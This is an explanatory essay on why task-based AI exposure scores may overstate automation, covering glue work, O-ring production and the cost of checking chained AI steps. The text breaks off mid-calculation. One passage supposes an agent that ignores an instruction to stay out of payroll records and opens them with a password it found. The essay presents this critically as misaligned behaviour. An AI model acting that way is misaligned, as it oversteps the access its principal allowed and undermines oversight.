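# Why automating every task may not automate the job, and what that means for overseeing AI agents

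## Jobs, task lists and the work between tasks

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) and employment usually treat a job as a set of tasks. They take an official list of an occupation's tasks, judge whether AI could do each one or speed it up, and combine the judgements into one figure for the occupation. People who evaluate AI systems also use benchmarks made up of separate tasks. This approach is natural because a task is small enough to test, while a whole job usually isn't. But it doesn't show whether a system that can do every task on a list can also do the job.

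*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic theory of how firms divide work between people and AI. One of its examples is a data scientist's job with five steps: define the business question, find and fetch the data, build the analysis, draft a report, and present the findings. Suppose a sales manager wants to know why customers are leaving. The data scientist must first find out whether "leaving" means cancelling a contract or not buying anything for three months, since two departments may count it differently. Another team owns the data, so somebody must ask for access, and somebody on that team must remember to mention that the table included trial accounts until March. Halfway through the analysis, the data scientist finds that most of the losses come from one discontinued product. The original question is now hardly worth answering, so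 the data scientist goes back to the manager with a better one. At the presentation, a director asks whether the number is safe to act on, and one person has to say yes and take the blame if it is not.

The five steps leave all of this out, and they do not produce a useful answer without it. We can call it glue work, meaning the work that joins tasks into a job.

### Task lists and exposure scores

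Most task lists in this research come from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. The current release, 31.0, has 1,016 occupation titles, 18,838 task statements and 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader descriptions that several occupations can share. In surveys, workers rate whether each task belongs to their job (relevance), how important it is, and how often they do it. According to the database's *Task Statements* documentation, a task is supplemental if its relevance is below 67% or its average importance is below 3.0, and core otherwise.

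O*NET's *Data Scientists* entry lists 16 tasks, including defining the question ("Identify business problems or management objectives"), cleaning data, comparing models, drawing charts and presenting results. It also has tasks for designing surveys and drawing samples, but none for finding data that already exist in the company or getting permission to use them. The tasks are in alphabetical order, so delivering the presentation appears above identifying the problem. O*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so Demirer and colleagues had to reconstruct it with a language model before they could study how one step leads to the next.

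An exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later scores. It asked human raters and, separately, the AI model GPT-4 whether access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. Tasks where it would not are labelled E0, tasks where the chatbot alone would suffice are E1, and tasks that would need extra software built on top of the model are E2. The paper then scored each occupation in three ways, counting core tasks double. The lower bound counts only E1 tasks, the usual figure adds E2 tasks at half weight, and the upper bound adds them at full weight. By the usual figure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about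 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

Researchers still use those 2023 ratings, although the systems they describe are long out of date. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the measure. Seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, rated 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. The AI they had to imagine is a current one, which can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own account. In the main versions each model also reads recent news and research about the task, splits the task into two to five subtasks, and bases its label on whichever part takes up most of the time. A quick AI-written memo therefore cannot make a day of physical inspection count as exposed. The occupation's score is a weighted sum:

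exposure = Σ (share of working time on the task) × (score of the task)

A task scores 1 if a general AI system alone could halve the time it takes, ½ if this would require further software, integration or image understanding, and 0 otherwise. Under the ratings that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, 23.0% of US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 27.7% under the 2023 ratings. Some occupations' scores changed considerably, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86.

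The results depend heavily on the ½ credit given to tasks that need further integration. If these tasks earn no credit, the new index puts 8.6 million workers above the threshold and the old one 5.5 million. If they earn full credit, the new index puts 45.0 million above it and the old one 74.1 million, so the old index now gives the higher count. Mouchel and colleagues regard the right amount of credit as a matter of judgement that no evidence about AI can settle. The choice matters for the data scientist because connecting an AI system to the company's own tables, permissions and definitions is a large part of fetching the data.

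### What "90% exposed" assumes

Take an occupation with ten tasks of equal weight, and suppose that AI can do nine of them and cannot do the tenth. Each of the nine scores 1 and the last scores 0:

(9 × 0.1 × 1) + (1 × 0.1 × 0) = 0.9

The occupation is 90% exposed, but that does not mean nine tenths of the job is about to disappear. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, describes people making this mistake when they hear that a job is "80% exposed" and picture 80% of it disappearing. Mouchel and colleagues warn that their own index is "not the share of an occupation that will be automated".

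A task gets a score of 1 if AI can at least halve the time it takes, so a job with 90% exposure may still require more than half of its original hours. Suppose each of the job's ten tasks takes four hours of a 40-hour week. If the nine exposed tasks now take two hours each and the tenth still takes four, the worker needs 22 hours, a saving of 45%. The true saving could be larger, because half is the minimum, but it can't be calculated from the score.

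Even if AI does the nine tasks outright, 0.9 means nine tenths of the job only if the list is complete and the weights match how the worker spends the week. The tasks must also be separable, so that removing nine leaves the tenth no harder than before. And their contributions must add up, so that failing at one task loses a tenth of the value, which is false wherever poor quality in one task spoils the others. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) bases its model of occupations on nearly the opposite premise, that the tasks in an occupation form an indivisible bundle and somebody or something must perform all of them.

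Completeness is the easiest of these assumptions to quantify. Suppose the same 40-hour week consists of ten listed tasks at three hours each and ten hours of glue work that no task statement covers. If AI takes over nine of the tasks, it saves 27 hours. The remaining 13 hours are about a third of the week, but the score is still 0.9 because it counts only listed tasks. The ten hours of glue work are hypothetical, and the true figure is harder to estimate.

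The exposure score also may not show which part of a job is automated. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) contrasts ride-hailing, where technology removed the need for drivers' expertise but not for drivers, with accounting, where it took over supporting tasks and left the expert work to accountants. Autor considers exposure "not a sufficient statistic" for either outcome.

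### What the lists leave out

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their method, that it is "unclear to what extent occupations can be entirely broken down into tasks". They worry that a task list may systematically omit things a person must tacitly know or do to perform the job competently. If so, they add, their analysis would largely fail. In *AI Exposure Scores*, a review of how policy analysts have used the 2023 ratings, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) likewise write that a list of tasks "cannot capture the connective tissue between items".

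They also cite some evidence that the problem affects the scores. When Yin and colleagues used three newer AI models to apply the 2023 rubric, the models' average exposure estimates differed by a factor of 3.6. The estimates differed most for supervisory roles and for occupations that mix thinking with physical work. This fits the idea that judgement and relationships are hard to infer from a task statement. However, differences between raters can have other causes, and they don't show which rater was right.

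The task lists do include some coordination. Two of the 16 tasks listed for data scientists clearly consist of dealing with other people: presenting results to management or other users, and recommending solutions to "key stakeholders". *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), which matches US job advertisements to the database's categories, found that the share involving supervision of people rose from 13.8% in 2015 to 14.8% in 2025. For software developers, managing people grew from 13.7% to 17.5% of the work activities. Workers also rate broad activities for the database, including coordination. *A Task-Interdependency Model of Complex Collaboration Towards Human-Centered Crowd Work* (2023) found that occupations with more intense coordination tend to pay more, with a correlation of 0.77 between coordination intensity and the logarithm of median wage. A correlation across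 occupations cannot establish that employers are paying for the coordination itself.

So the lists record coordination when it is someone's recognised duty and produces something such as a schedule or a presentation. They capture much less of the coordination that happens in passing, such as the remark about trial accounts.

The closest thing to a measure of the work between tasks is a study of how working time divides among the listed tasks. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) converts workers' answers about how often they do each task into yearly counts. A daily task counts 260 times a year, and a task done hourly or more often counts 2,080 times. Dividing each count by the occupation's total gives the task's share. Across 290 occupations, the largest task takes about 12% of the work on average, the top three take 31% and the top five 46%. The median occupation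 has 19 tasks. Weighting tasks this way can substantially change estimates of exposure to AI. If AI could do everything in a 19-task job except the three biggest tasks, a simple count would put exposure at 16/19, or 84%, while the average time shares would put it at 69%.

Bouquet and Sheffi use task frequency as a proxy for time because O*NET has no data on how long a task takes. An analysis that fills two full weeks a year therefore gets a far smaller share than a daily email. To test how much this matters, they doubled the weight of non-routine tasks, and the original shares still accounted for 86% of the variation in the new ones. At five times the weight, this fell to 56%. The method has a more basic problem with glue work, which the task lists leave out. The shares of the listed tasks must add up to 100%, so an afternoon spent trying to get access to a table has a share of zero, and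 the method assigns its hours to the listed tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that the lists are "not a full census of workplace activities", and their figures cannot be used to estimate how much work is unlisted.

### How pieces of work fit together

Sociologists and management scholars have studied the work that task lists leave out for decades, mostly without considering AI. In the 1980s the sociologist Anselm Strauss called it articulation work. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) describes Strauss's idea as the scheduling, adjusting and reconciling that a project requires but that is not part of its substance. Task analysis misses this work because the work produces no deliverable of its own. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of how people and AI agents collaborate in science, includes repair in its definition, since somebody has to fix the arrangement when the parts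 stop fitting together.

A recent example comes from *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of getting an AI tool accepted in an organisation. Much of the effort went into territorial disputes and bureaucracy, and one obstacle held the work up for months until a senior academic intervened. It is hard to imagine a task statement that would cover this work. *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (2026), a proposal for teams in a rover-building competition, similarly attributes losses in engineering work to unclear tasks, fragmented communication and the late discovery that two subsystems are incompatible. The paper is a design argument and does not measure whether AI help with these problems improves a team's results.

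In the 1990s, the management scholars Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston defined coordination more generally as the management of dependencies between activities. The report depends on the cleaned table, so somebody has to tell the writer when the table is ready. Two analysts need the same server on the same night, so somebody has to decide who goes first. On this view, the need for coordination comes from the relations between tasks, so inspecting each task by itself will never reveal it. A firm can therefore sometimes avoid coordination by removing the dependency, for instance by buying a second server.

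An older classification, by the organisation theorist James Thompson, sorts dependencies by how units rely on one another. In pooled interdependence, each unit contributes to a common result without needing the others, as when ten branches send in sales figures that head office adds up. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next one's input, as when cleaned data go to an analyst. In reciprocal interdependence, each unit's work affects the other's, as when a manager's question shapes an analysis, the analysis changes the question, and both people have to keep adjusting. Thompson considered this the kind that took the most effort to coordinate.

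In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) draws on these types to argue that firms coordinate more than they need to. Under a test Ju borrows from distributed computing, a task passes if new information can never force someone to withdraw an earlier result. Several workers or AI agents can work on such a task separately and still get a correct answer. Ju used a language model to classify 13,417 core tasks from O*NET and found that 41.5% pass, including 52% in the sciences and 32% in management. Among 65 standard business workflows, 74% passed, and the 17 that failed all involved dividing up something finite, such as a budget or headcount. In simulations with three AI models, agents that could not coordinate never produced a valid budget allocation but nearly always succeeded on tasks whose parts simply add up.

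These percentages describe the structure of tasks under one way of splitting them, and they do not count coordinating duties. When Ju reclassified ten of the workflows under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category. The test also checks only correctness, so a report that passes it may still be late or answer a question nobody needs answered any more. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat glue work as fixed, since some of it comes from how a firm chooses to divide the work. However, *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* reports an observation by the researchers Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon that the burden of coordination moves elsewhere as tools improve, rather than disappearing.

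### The parts of glue work, and two ways an agent can fail

Dividing glue work into four components helps show what AI can take over. Coordination means managing dependencies, including hand-offs, in which one worker or system passes unfinished work to another. Finding context means discovering the facts, purposes and unwritten rules that a task statement takes for granted, such as the two meanings of "leaving". Handling exceptions means noticing cases that the instructions do not cover and deciding what to do about them. Accountability means answering for the result, so that others have a person to question, blame and ask for a correction.

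These categories can overlap. The trial accounts are context if a colleague mentions them in time, and an exception if the data scientist discovers them the night before the presentation. Accountability also differs from the rest. It may take very little time, and doing everything else well does not make a worker or system answerable to anyone.

Here, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools. To answer the sales manager's question, it might query the database, run the analysis and email the report. When several agents share the work, it still has to be joined together. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that groups of agents face much the same problems as human organisations in dividing work, coordinating it and preserving the context of a task.

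An agent can go wrong by being unreliable or by being misaligned. Unreliable behaviour is a mistake or omission by an agent that is trying to do what its user asked. For example, an agent might count trial accounts as lost customers because nothing in the table marks them. Misaligned behaviour is pursuing something the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) did not want, or disregarding a limit the agent was given. Suppose an agent is told to stay out of the payroll records but finds that they would improve its analysis, and opens them with a password it found in a shared folder. Its behaviour is misaligned even if the resulting report is excellent.

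An agent that skips a check may have overlooked it, or may have noticed the instruction and ignored it to finish sooner, and the finished report will be identical either way. Telling the two apart takes evidence about how the agent worked, such as a log of its actions or a repeat of the task with the instruction made unmistakable. Clearer instructions and better data can fix an oversight, but they do little about an agent that understood the limit and went past it. In that case, the payroll records need a lock that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

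## Why one weak task limits the whole job

An agent that counts trial accounts as lost customers gives the sales manager the wrong answer, even if it does the data scientist's other four steps well. Adding up the tasks would give a score of four out of five, but the manager can't use the answer.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, set out the model that economists use for production of this kind. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires n tasks, such as installing the brakes in a car factory. Kremer defines a worker's quality at a task, q, as the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 therefore means an expected loss of 5%. Leaving aside capital and scale, output is the product of the qualities:

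output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten tasks at 0.95 each, output is 0.60 of the maximum. At 0.99 each, it is 0.90, which is 50% higher. The occupation that scored 90% on exposure did so because AI could do nine of its ten tasks. If AI does those nine at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.3, output is only 0.27 of the maximum.

Kremer mainly wanted to explain wages and why some countries are so much richer than others. Improving one task is worth more when the other tasks go well, so firms with good workers gain most from hiring another good one. Skilled workers therefore end up at the same firms, and wages rise steeply with skill. The same reasoning suggests that a reliable AI system is worth most in a process that is already reliable. But Kremer assumed for simplicity that each task has its own worker, so his model doesn't cover what happens when one person does several tasks and a machine takes over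 some of them.

### When a machine takes some of the tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's formula to a single job. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a × (hours spent on it), where a is the worker's productivity. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ for a rent r. The machine needs none of the worker's time, so the worker can spend the freed hours on the remaining tasks. Since the tasks are all alike in the model, the worker does best to divide the time evenly. If the machine does k tasks, then, in the version of the algebra that aleximas sets out:

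output = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

The following example applies this formula to invented numbers. There are three tasks, and a and h both equal 1, so the worker's quality on a task is the share of time the worker spends on it. The machine has quality 0.4 on every task.

| Tasks the machine does | Qualities of the three tasks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
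| 2 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.064 |

Automating all three tasks produces less than half as much as leaving one to a person, even though the machine beats the unaided worker on every task, 0.4 against 0.33. A task-by-task comparison would wrongly favour full automation because it compares the machine with a worker doing all three tasks, when the alternative is a worker doing only one.

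For the same reason, a machine can be worth using even when it is worse than the worker it replaces on a task. In this example, automating one task raises output if the machine's quality is above 0.15, less than half the worker's original 0.33, because the worker's quality on the other two tasks rises from 0.33 to 0.5. Automating a second task raises output further if the machine's quality is above 0.25. Automating the third would raise it only if the machine's quality were above 1, the quality of a worker who does only that task.

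These rising thresholds illustrate one of Gans and Goldfarb's three results, that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Another is that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve gradually. Suppose renting a machine for each task costs 0.1 units of output. At a machine quality of 0.48, the firm does best with no machines. At 0.5, it does best by automating two tasks, which leaves it with 0.05 after rent, compared with 0.037 if it automates none and 0.025 if it automates only one.

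They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans connects this remark to the model, with examples such as a lawyer who spends less time on document review and more on strategy. In the three-task example, a firm without machines loses 0.037 of output if its worker leaves. Once machines do two of the tasks, it loses 0.096, because output falls from 0.16 to 0.064 even when a machine takes over the last task. If machines cost almost nothing, the most the firm would pay to keep the worker is now 2.6 times as high. How much of that the worker receives depends on bargaining and on how many other people could do the remaining task.

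### Wages and demand

Full automation saves a firm the worker's wage. In the example, the firm makes more profit without the person if the wage is more than 0.096 units of output plus the rent on one more machine.

Suppose a unit of output sells for $1,000 and rents are negligible. A worker without machines produces $37 worth, so a firm that was at least breaking even paid the worker no more than that. Once two tasks are automated, keeping the worker on the third brings in an extra $96, well above a wage of $35. But competitors can buy the same machines, and the price may fall. At $300 a unit, the worker adds only $29, which is less than the wage, so the firm makes more by automating everything, although its output falls by 60%.

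In Kremer's model, firms can also copy the whole process as often as they like. Three fully automated copies would produce 0.192 in total, more than the 0.16 from one person working with machines. If machines are cheap and customers accept quantity in place of quality, this strengthens the case for full automation. It wouldn't help the sales manager, who can't substitute three poor answers for one right one.

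Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores will overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that doing one well raises the value of doing the others well. Their conclusion depends on demand. In the example, a worker with two automated tasks produces 4.3 times as much as before. If customers buy no more than they did, the firm needs only 23% of its workers, so 77% lose their jobs even though only 67% of the tasks were automated. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, employment can grow instead.

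The number of tasks in a job matters too. aleximas compares a firm that spends $10 million to automate the only remaining human task in a job with one that spends the same amount on one task out of twenty. Only the first firm can stop paying the worker. aleximas therefore expects more displacement in trucking and warehousing, where a few core tasks make up most of the job, than in management consulting, even though consulting has higher exposure scores. One reader applied the same argument to office workers, warning that "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not."

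### Learning from neighbouring tasks

Doing one task often makes a person better at related ones. The economist Philip Trammell starts from this idea in *Workflows and Automation* and suggests that it may be why employers hire people for whole jobs and seldom pay by the task. The focus effect, which is economists' term for the gain from spending freed time on fewer tasks, assumes instead that people do a task at least as well when they no longer do the tasks around it.

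In Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, Trammell gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. Suppose each task takes four hours and AI takes over the writing. If the programmer is a quarter less productive at debugging code they didn't write, debugging now takes five hours and twenty minutes, and AI saves two hours and forty minutes instead of four hours. If the programmer is half as productive, debugging takes eight hours and AI saves nothing. The programmer may then sensibly keep writing some code by hand.

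If AI later learns to debug as well, that saves all eight hours at once, even though automating the first task saved none. Trammell calls the relationship between automation and output convex, meaning that each further step can add more than the one before. The relationship could be even steeper if machines also learn by doing, since one system could work across more tasks than any person does. Automating two jobs would then have more than twice the effect of automating one.

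In the three-task example, by contrast, automating the last task made output fall. The two mechanisms affect the person who remains differently. In Gans and Goldfarb's, that person has more time and does better work, while in Trammell's they have lost the practice and knowledge that came from doing the other tasks. Both effects can occur in the same job. If the person left with one task in the example loses 60% of their quality because they no longer understand the other two, output falls from 0.16 to 0.064, the same as the machines would achieve alone.

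Trammell says an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found "basically just that". They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which is now well out of date but could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library. The AI group scored 17% lower and was not significantly faster on average.

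The experiment supports the first half of Trammell's argument, that people learn less about work they hand over. It didn't measure how long participants would have taken to debug the AI's code, so it doesn't show how much of the time saved would be lost to slower debugging. Participants who delegated everything gained some speed but learned little, while those who asked conceptual questions or requested explanations learned much more. A stronger model might also leave fewer bugs, so not knowing the code would matter less.

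### Whether tasks really multiply

Many jobs contain both kinds of work. Steps multiply when they all go into one result, as in a recipe or a computer program. Separate results usually add up. A support worker who mishandles one complaint out of twenty has still solved the other nineteen. The data scientist's steps multiply within a project, but the year's projects mostly add up. If an agent ruins one project in twelve, the firm loses about a twelfth of the value, but if it makes the same serious mistake in every project, the firm may lose nearly all of it.

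Even within one project, multiplying the task qualities is only one possible way to calculate output. The next table uses the three-task example to compare this rule with two others, in which output is the average of the task qualities or the quality of the worst task.

| Tasks the machine does | Qualities multiplied | Qualities averaged | Worst task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
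| 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Leaving one task to a person also beats full automation under averaging, by a factor of 1.5 rather than 2.5, so the conclusion does not depend on multiplication. It does assume that a person who spends three times as long on a task does it three times as well, which is generous for most work. An extra day may greatly improve an analysis but will not do much for a ten-minute presentation. If the person could never score above 0.5, keeping them on the last task would still give 0.08 under multiplication, against 0.064 for full automation. If they could never score above 0.4, keeping them would add nothing.

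When only the worst task counts, the person adds nothing either, because the machine's 0.4 on the other tasks caps the result. For example, even a brilliant presenter can't make up for an analysis of the wrong customers. The result therefore depends heavily on which task the person keeps. If the machine's qualities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, full automation would give 0.081 under multiplication. Putting a fully focused person on the weak task would raise that to 0.81.

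*Automation Enables Specialization* provides some direct evidence for the focus effect from a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan goods and take payment. The experiment rotated cashiers between doing both tasks and only scanning. They scanned over 10% faster when they did not have to take payment, and neither learning nor a different mix of customers explained the change. However, the experiment measured speed at a simple task, while most of the argument about professional jobs concerns quality.

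For office work, the best evidence comes from employment data. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* to identify the AI applications that firms built between 2010 and 2023, and matched these to the tasks of each occupation. They then distinguished an occupation's average exposure to AI from how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with two examples. Automatic telephone switching took over most of what operators did, while a tool that files expense reports for academic economists frees time for the rest of their job.

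Firms can adopt AI more cheaply if they usually hire from universities with fast-growing numbers of AI graduates. Hampole and colleagues used this difference to separate the effect of AI from other reasons a firm might grow or shrink. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised that share by about 7.5%. This is what one would expect if workers move their freed time to the remaining tasks, but it can't distinguish multiplication from milder forms of complementarity. The data also end before most firms had used generative AI, let alone agents.

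When automation frees up workers' time, they may not spend it where it is most useful. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans considers jobs in which people can spend extra time on tasks they enjoy. A firm can pay for a minimum amount of time on each task, but these minimums cannot stop workers from spending longer on the tasks they like. A software engineer who no longer has to write documentation might use the time to refine a favourite tool instead of fixing a customer's problem.

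Whether tasks are complements can also depend on what the firm knows about its workers. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) models workers who know which tasks they like and a firm that does not. If this gap is small, automating one task makes it cheaper to have people do the others, and the tasks are substitutes. If the gap is large, automating one task can make the others more expensive and raise the surplus that workers generate. The same two tasks could be complements in one firm and substitutes in another.

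We could settle the matter for a given job by recording how long people spend on each task before and after automation, and how well they do the tasks they keep. Gans lists both among the data that researchers should collect. Until those data exist, multiplication is a good description of particular failures, such as the trial accounts, but a much less certain one of whole occupations.

### When the machine is as good as the focused worker

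As machines improve, the remaining person first becomes more valuable and then less. In the three-task example, a person on the last task adds θ² − θ³ to output, where θ is machine quality. This contribution is 0.096 at θ = 0.4, peaks at 0.148 at θ = 2/3, and falls to 0.081 at θ = 0.9. It reaches zero at θ = 1, when the machine does the task as well as a person who has no other tasks. From then on, any wage above the machine's rent is a reason to automate the last task. Rising pay in a partly automated job is therefore poor evidence that the job is safe.

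Autor describes the same change for a whole economy by asking whether anyone would miss us if we stopped working. As long as some tasks still need people, human labour multiplies what computers contribute, so its value grows with computing power. Once machines can do every task, human labour adds to their output instead of multiplying it. An hour of work is then worth only the computing resources it saves, and that amount stays constant however large the economy becomes.

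Before that point, the unautomated tasks can hold back growth considerably. Autor cites a calculation by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that assumes tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and under that assumption even infinitely productive AI in software would raise total output by only about 2%. A summary of their talk from Princeton (2026) reports a simulation in which AI eventually produces explosive growth, but weak links delay it by 75 years. That figure comes from a speculative extension of a model of past growth, and the delay would be shorter if the last tasks turned out to be easier to automate than the model assumes.

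The work that people keep may speed up automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the tasks people still do produce data, which accumulates until machines can take over those tasks. A data scientist who spends each week correcting an agent's customer definitions may be producing the examples from which the next agent learns to get them right. Whether it does depends largely on whether anyone records those corrections and whether next year's exceptions resemble this year's.

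## Chains of AI steps and the cost of checking them

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a machine that takes over a task needs none of the worker's time. With real AI systems, a person usually has to explain the request and check the result. Demirer and colleagues build their theory of automation around the time this takes. They treat a job as a series of steps in a fixed order, and the firm chooses how to carry out each one. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the output straight to another AI step without a person checking it.

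Automated steps therefore always belong to an AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output. The data scientist might ask an agent for a finished report on why customers are leaving. The agent fetches the data, analyses it and drafts the report, and the data scientist checks only the draft. Fetching and analysing are then automated steps, and drafting is an augmented one.

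### What a chain costs

Each AI attempt at a step succeeds with some probability q and takes a fixed amount of the worker's time for the request and the check. If the output is wrong, the worker tries again until it is right. A step that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so it costs twice the time of one attempt. In a chain, every step has to succeed in the same attempt, so the probabilities multiply, as in O-ring production:

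expected cost of a chain = (time to request and check the last step) ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to the chain causes more failed attempts, but each attempt still takes only as long as checking the last step. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a three-step chain.

| Step | Time by hand | Human time per AI attempt | AI success probability | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
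| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the firm decides step by step, a person does the first two and AI does the third, at a cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three and the worker checks only the last, the cost is:

4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 4 ÷ 0.2565 = 15.6

The worker needs nearly four attempts on average, but each takes only 4 units of time.

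The cheapest arrangement gives the second step to AI, even though a person could do it in about half the time. This is because the first step takes 25 units to do by hand and just as long to check. AI nearly always gets the first step right, so the firm saves most by not checking it, but it can skip that check only if the output goes straight to another AI step. The second step is worth giving to AI because it connects the first step to the third. Without the first step, chaining the other two would cost 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing the second by hand, so the firm would leave the second step to a person.

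Demirer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. However much better people are at a step, some combination of neighbouring steps makes it cheapest to give the step to AI. Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, told Burnham in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that one very hard task can "undermine the entire operation". In the three-step example, though, the second step goes back to a person only if AI's success rate on it falls below about 12%.

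### Why the order of the steps matters

Another of their examples has four steps. Two are the hard step from the table above. The other two are easier for AI. Each takes 8 units by hand or 6 per AI attempt, and 70% of attempts succeed. Neither kind is worth giving to AI on its own, since with AI the easier step would take 8.6 units and the hard one 11.7.

If easier and hard steps alternate, an AI chain of two neighbouring steps takes at least 16.7 units, compared with 14 by hand, so the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units. If the two easier steps come one after the other, AI can do both in 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 units instead of 16, which brings the total down to 24.2. The two workflows have the same steps and the same exposure score, but AI does none of the steps in the first and half of them in the second.

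Demirer and colleagues call the AI-suitable steps in the alternating workflow fragmented, and they compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI research the topic, draft the slides and produce examples in one go before the class, while a tutor needs similar help between the student's questions. They also analyse a simplified case where every check takes the same time and doing any step by hand takes at least that long. In that case, the order of the steps affects their fragmentation measure only through the sum of the products of neighbouring steps' success probabilities. The higher the sum, the less time the work tends to take. For the success probabilities above, the sum is 0.63 when the steps alternate and 0.79 when the easier ones come first.

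### Evidence from how people use AI

Demirer and colleagues test the theory on 872 US occupations, using about 18,000 O*NET tasks as proxies for steps. They identify which tasks people give to AI using Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. The index has usable records of AI use for 2,347 of the tasks, or 13%. They count the rest as manual, including tasks whose conversations Anthropic withheld for privacy.

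They first test whether the tasks AI does come in runs. The average run is 1.45 tasks long, longer than in random reorderings of the same tasks. They then compare similar tasks in different occupations. AI is about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also does the one just before it, and the same is true for the one just after. The difference shrinks to 5 or 6 points among related occupations. Whether AI does a task two places away makes little difference.

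The third test concerns fragmentation. Among occupations with equal exposure, those whose AI-suitable tasks are scattered should use less AI. The February 2026 version of the paper reported this effect, but the current version, which counts more tasks as exposed, finds no clear effect in the O*NET data. It does find an effect across 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order. But Demirer and colleagues matched those steps to O*NET tasks by similarity of wording, and only 15% matched closely enough to be given the O*NET task's label. The estimated effect also varies nearly sixfold depending on how close a match they require. The evidence is therefore weakest for the prediction that would most change how we read exposure scores.

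A further weakness is that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, put the O*NET tasks in order. It may have placed similar tasks together. Similar tasks are probably also alike in whether people use AI for them, so the grouping alone could produce runs of AI tasks that match no real workflow. Demirer and colleagues tested the model on 345 business processes with a documented order. It put 70% of neighbouring steps the right way round, compared with 50% by chance, and recovered the whole sequence in 24% of cases. On logs of work that organisations had carried out, such as collecting traffic fines and treating sepsis, it got 68% of neighbouring pairs right. Many of its mistakes came from terse labels. In a log of travel claims, it put "Request Payment" first, as if an employee were asking for money, but this was the finance system's second-to-last step.

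These results make it unlikely that the runs are purely an artefact. In processes where practitioners ordered the steps, AI steps also form slightly longer runs than chance would produce (1.16 steps against 1.09).

However, none of these data measure checking. Two neighbouring tasks count as a chain if people use Claude for both, even if they read all of the first task's output before starting the second. For 69% of the AI tasks, people mostly worked through the task with Claude rather than handing it over. The learning between related tasks that Trammell describes in *Workflows and Automation* could also produce clusters. The tests therefore support the claim that AI use clusters, but they can't establish that firms cluster it to reduce checking.

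### When the final check misses errors

The cost formula assumes that the worker always recognises a bad output. Suppose instead that the final check misses a tenth of bad outputs, and that the worker never rejects a good one. Demirer and colleagues do not consider this case, but it is easy to add to their three-step example. Each attempt at the chain is good with probability 0.2565 and bad with probability 0.7435, so:

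accepted and right = 0.2565

accepted and wrong = 0.1 × 0.7435 = 0.0744

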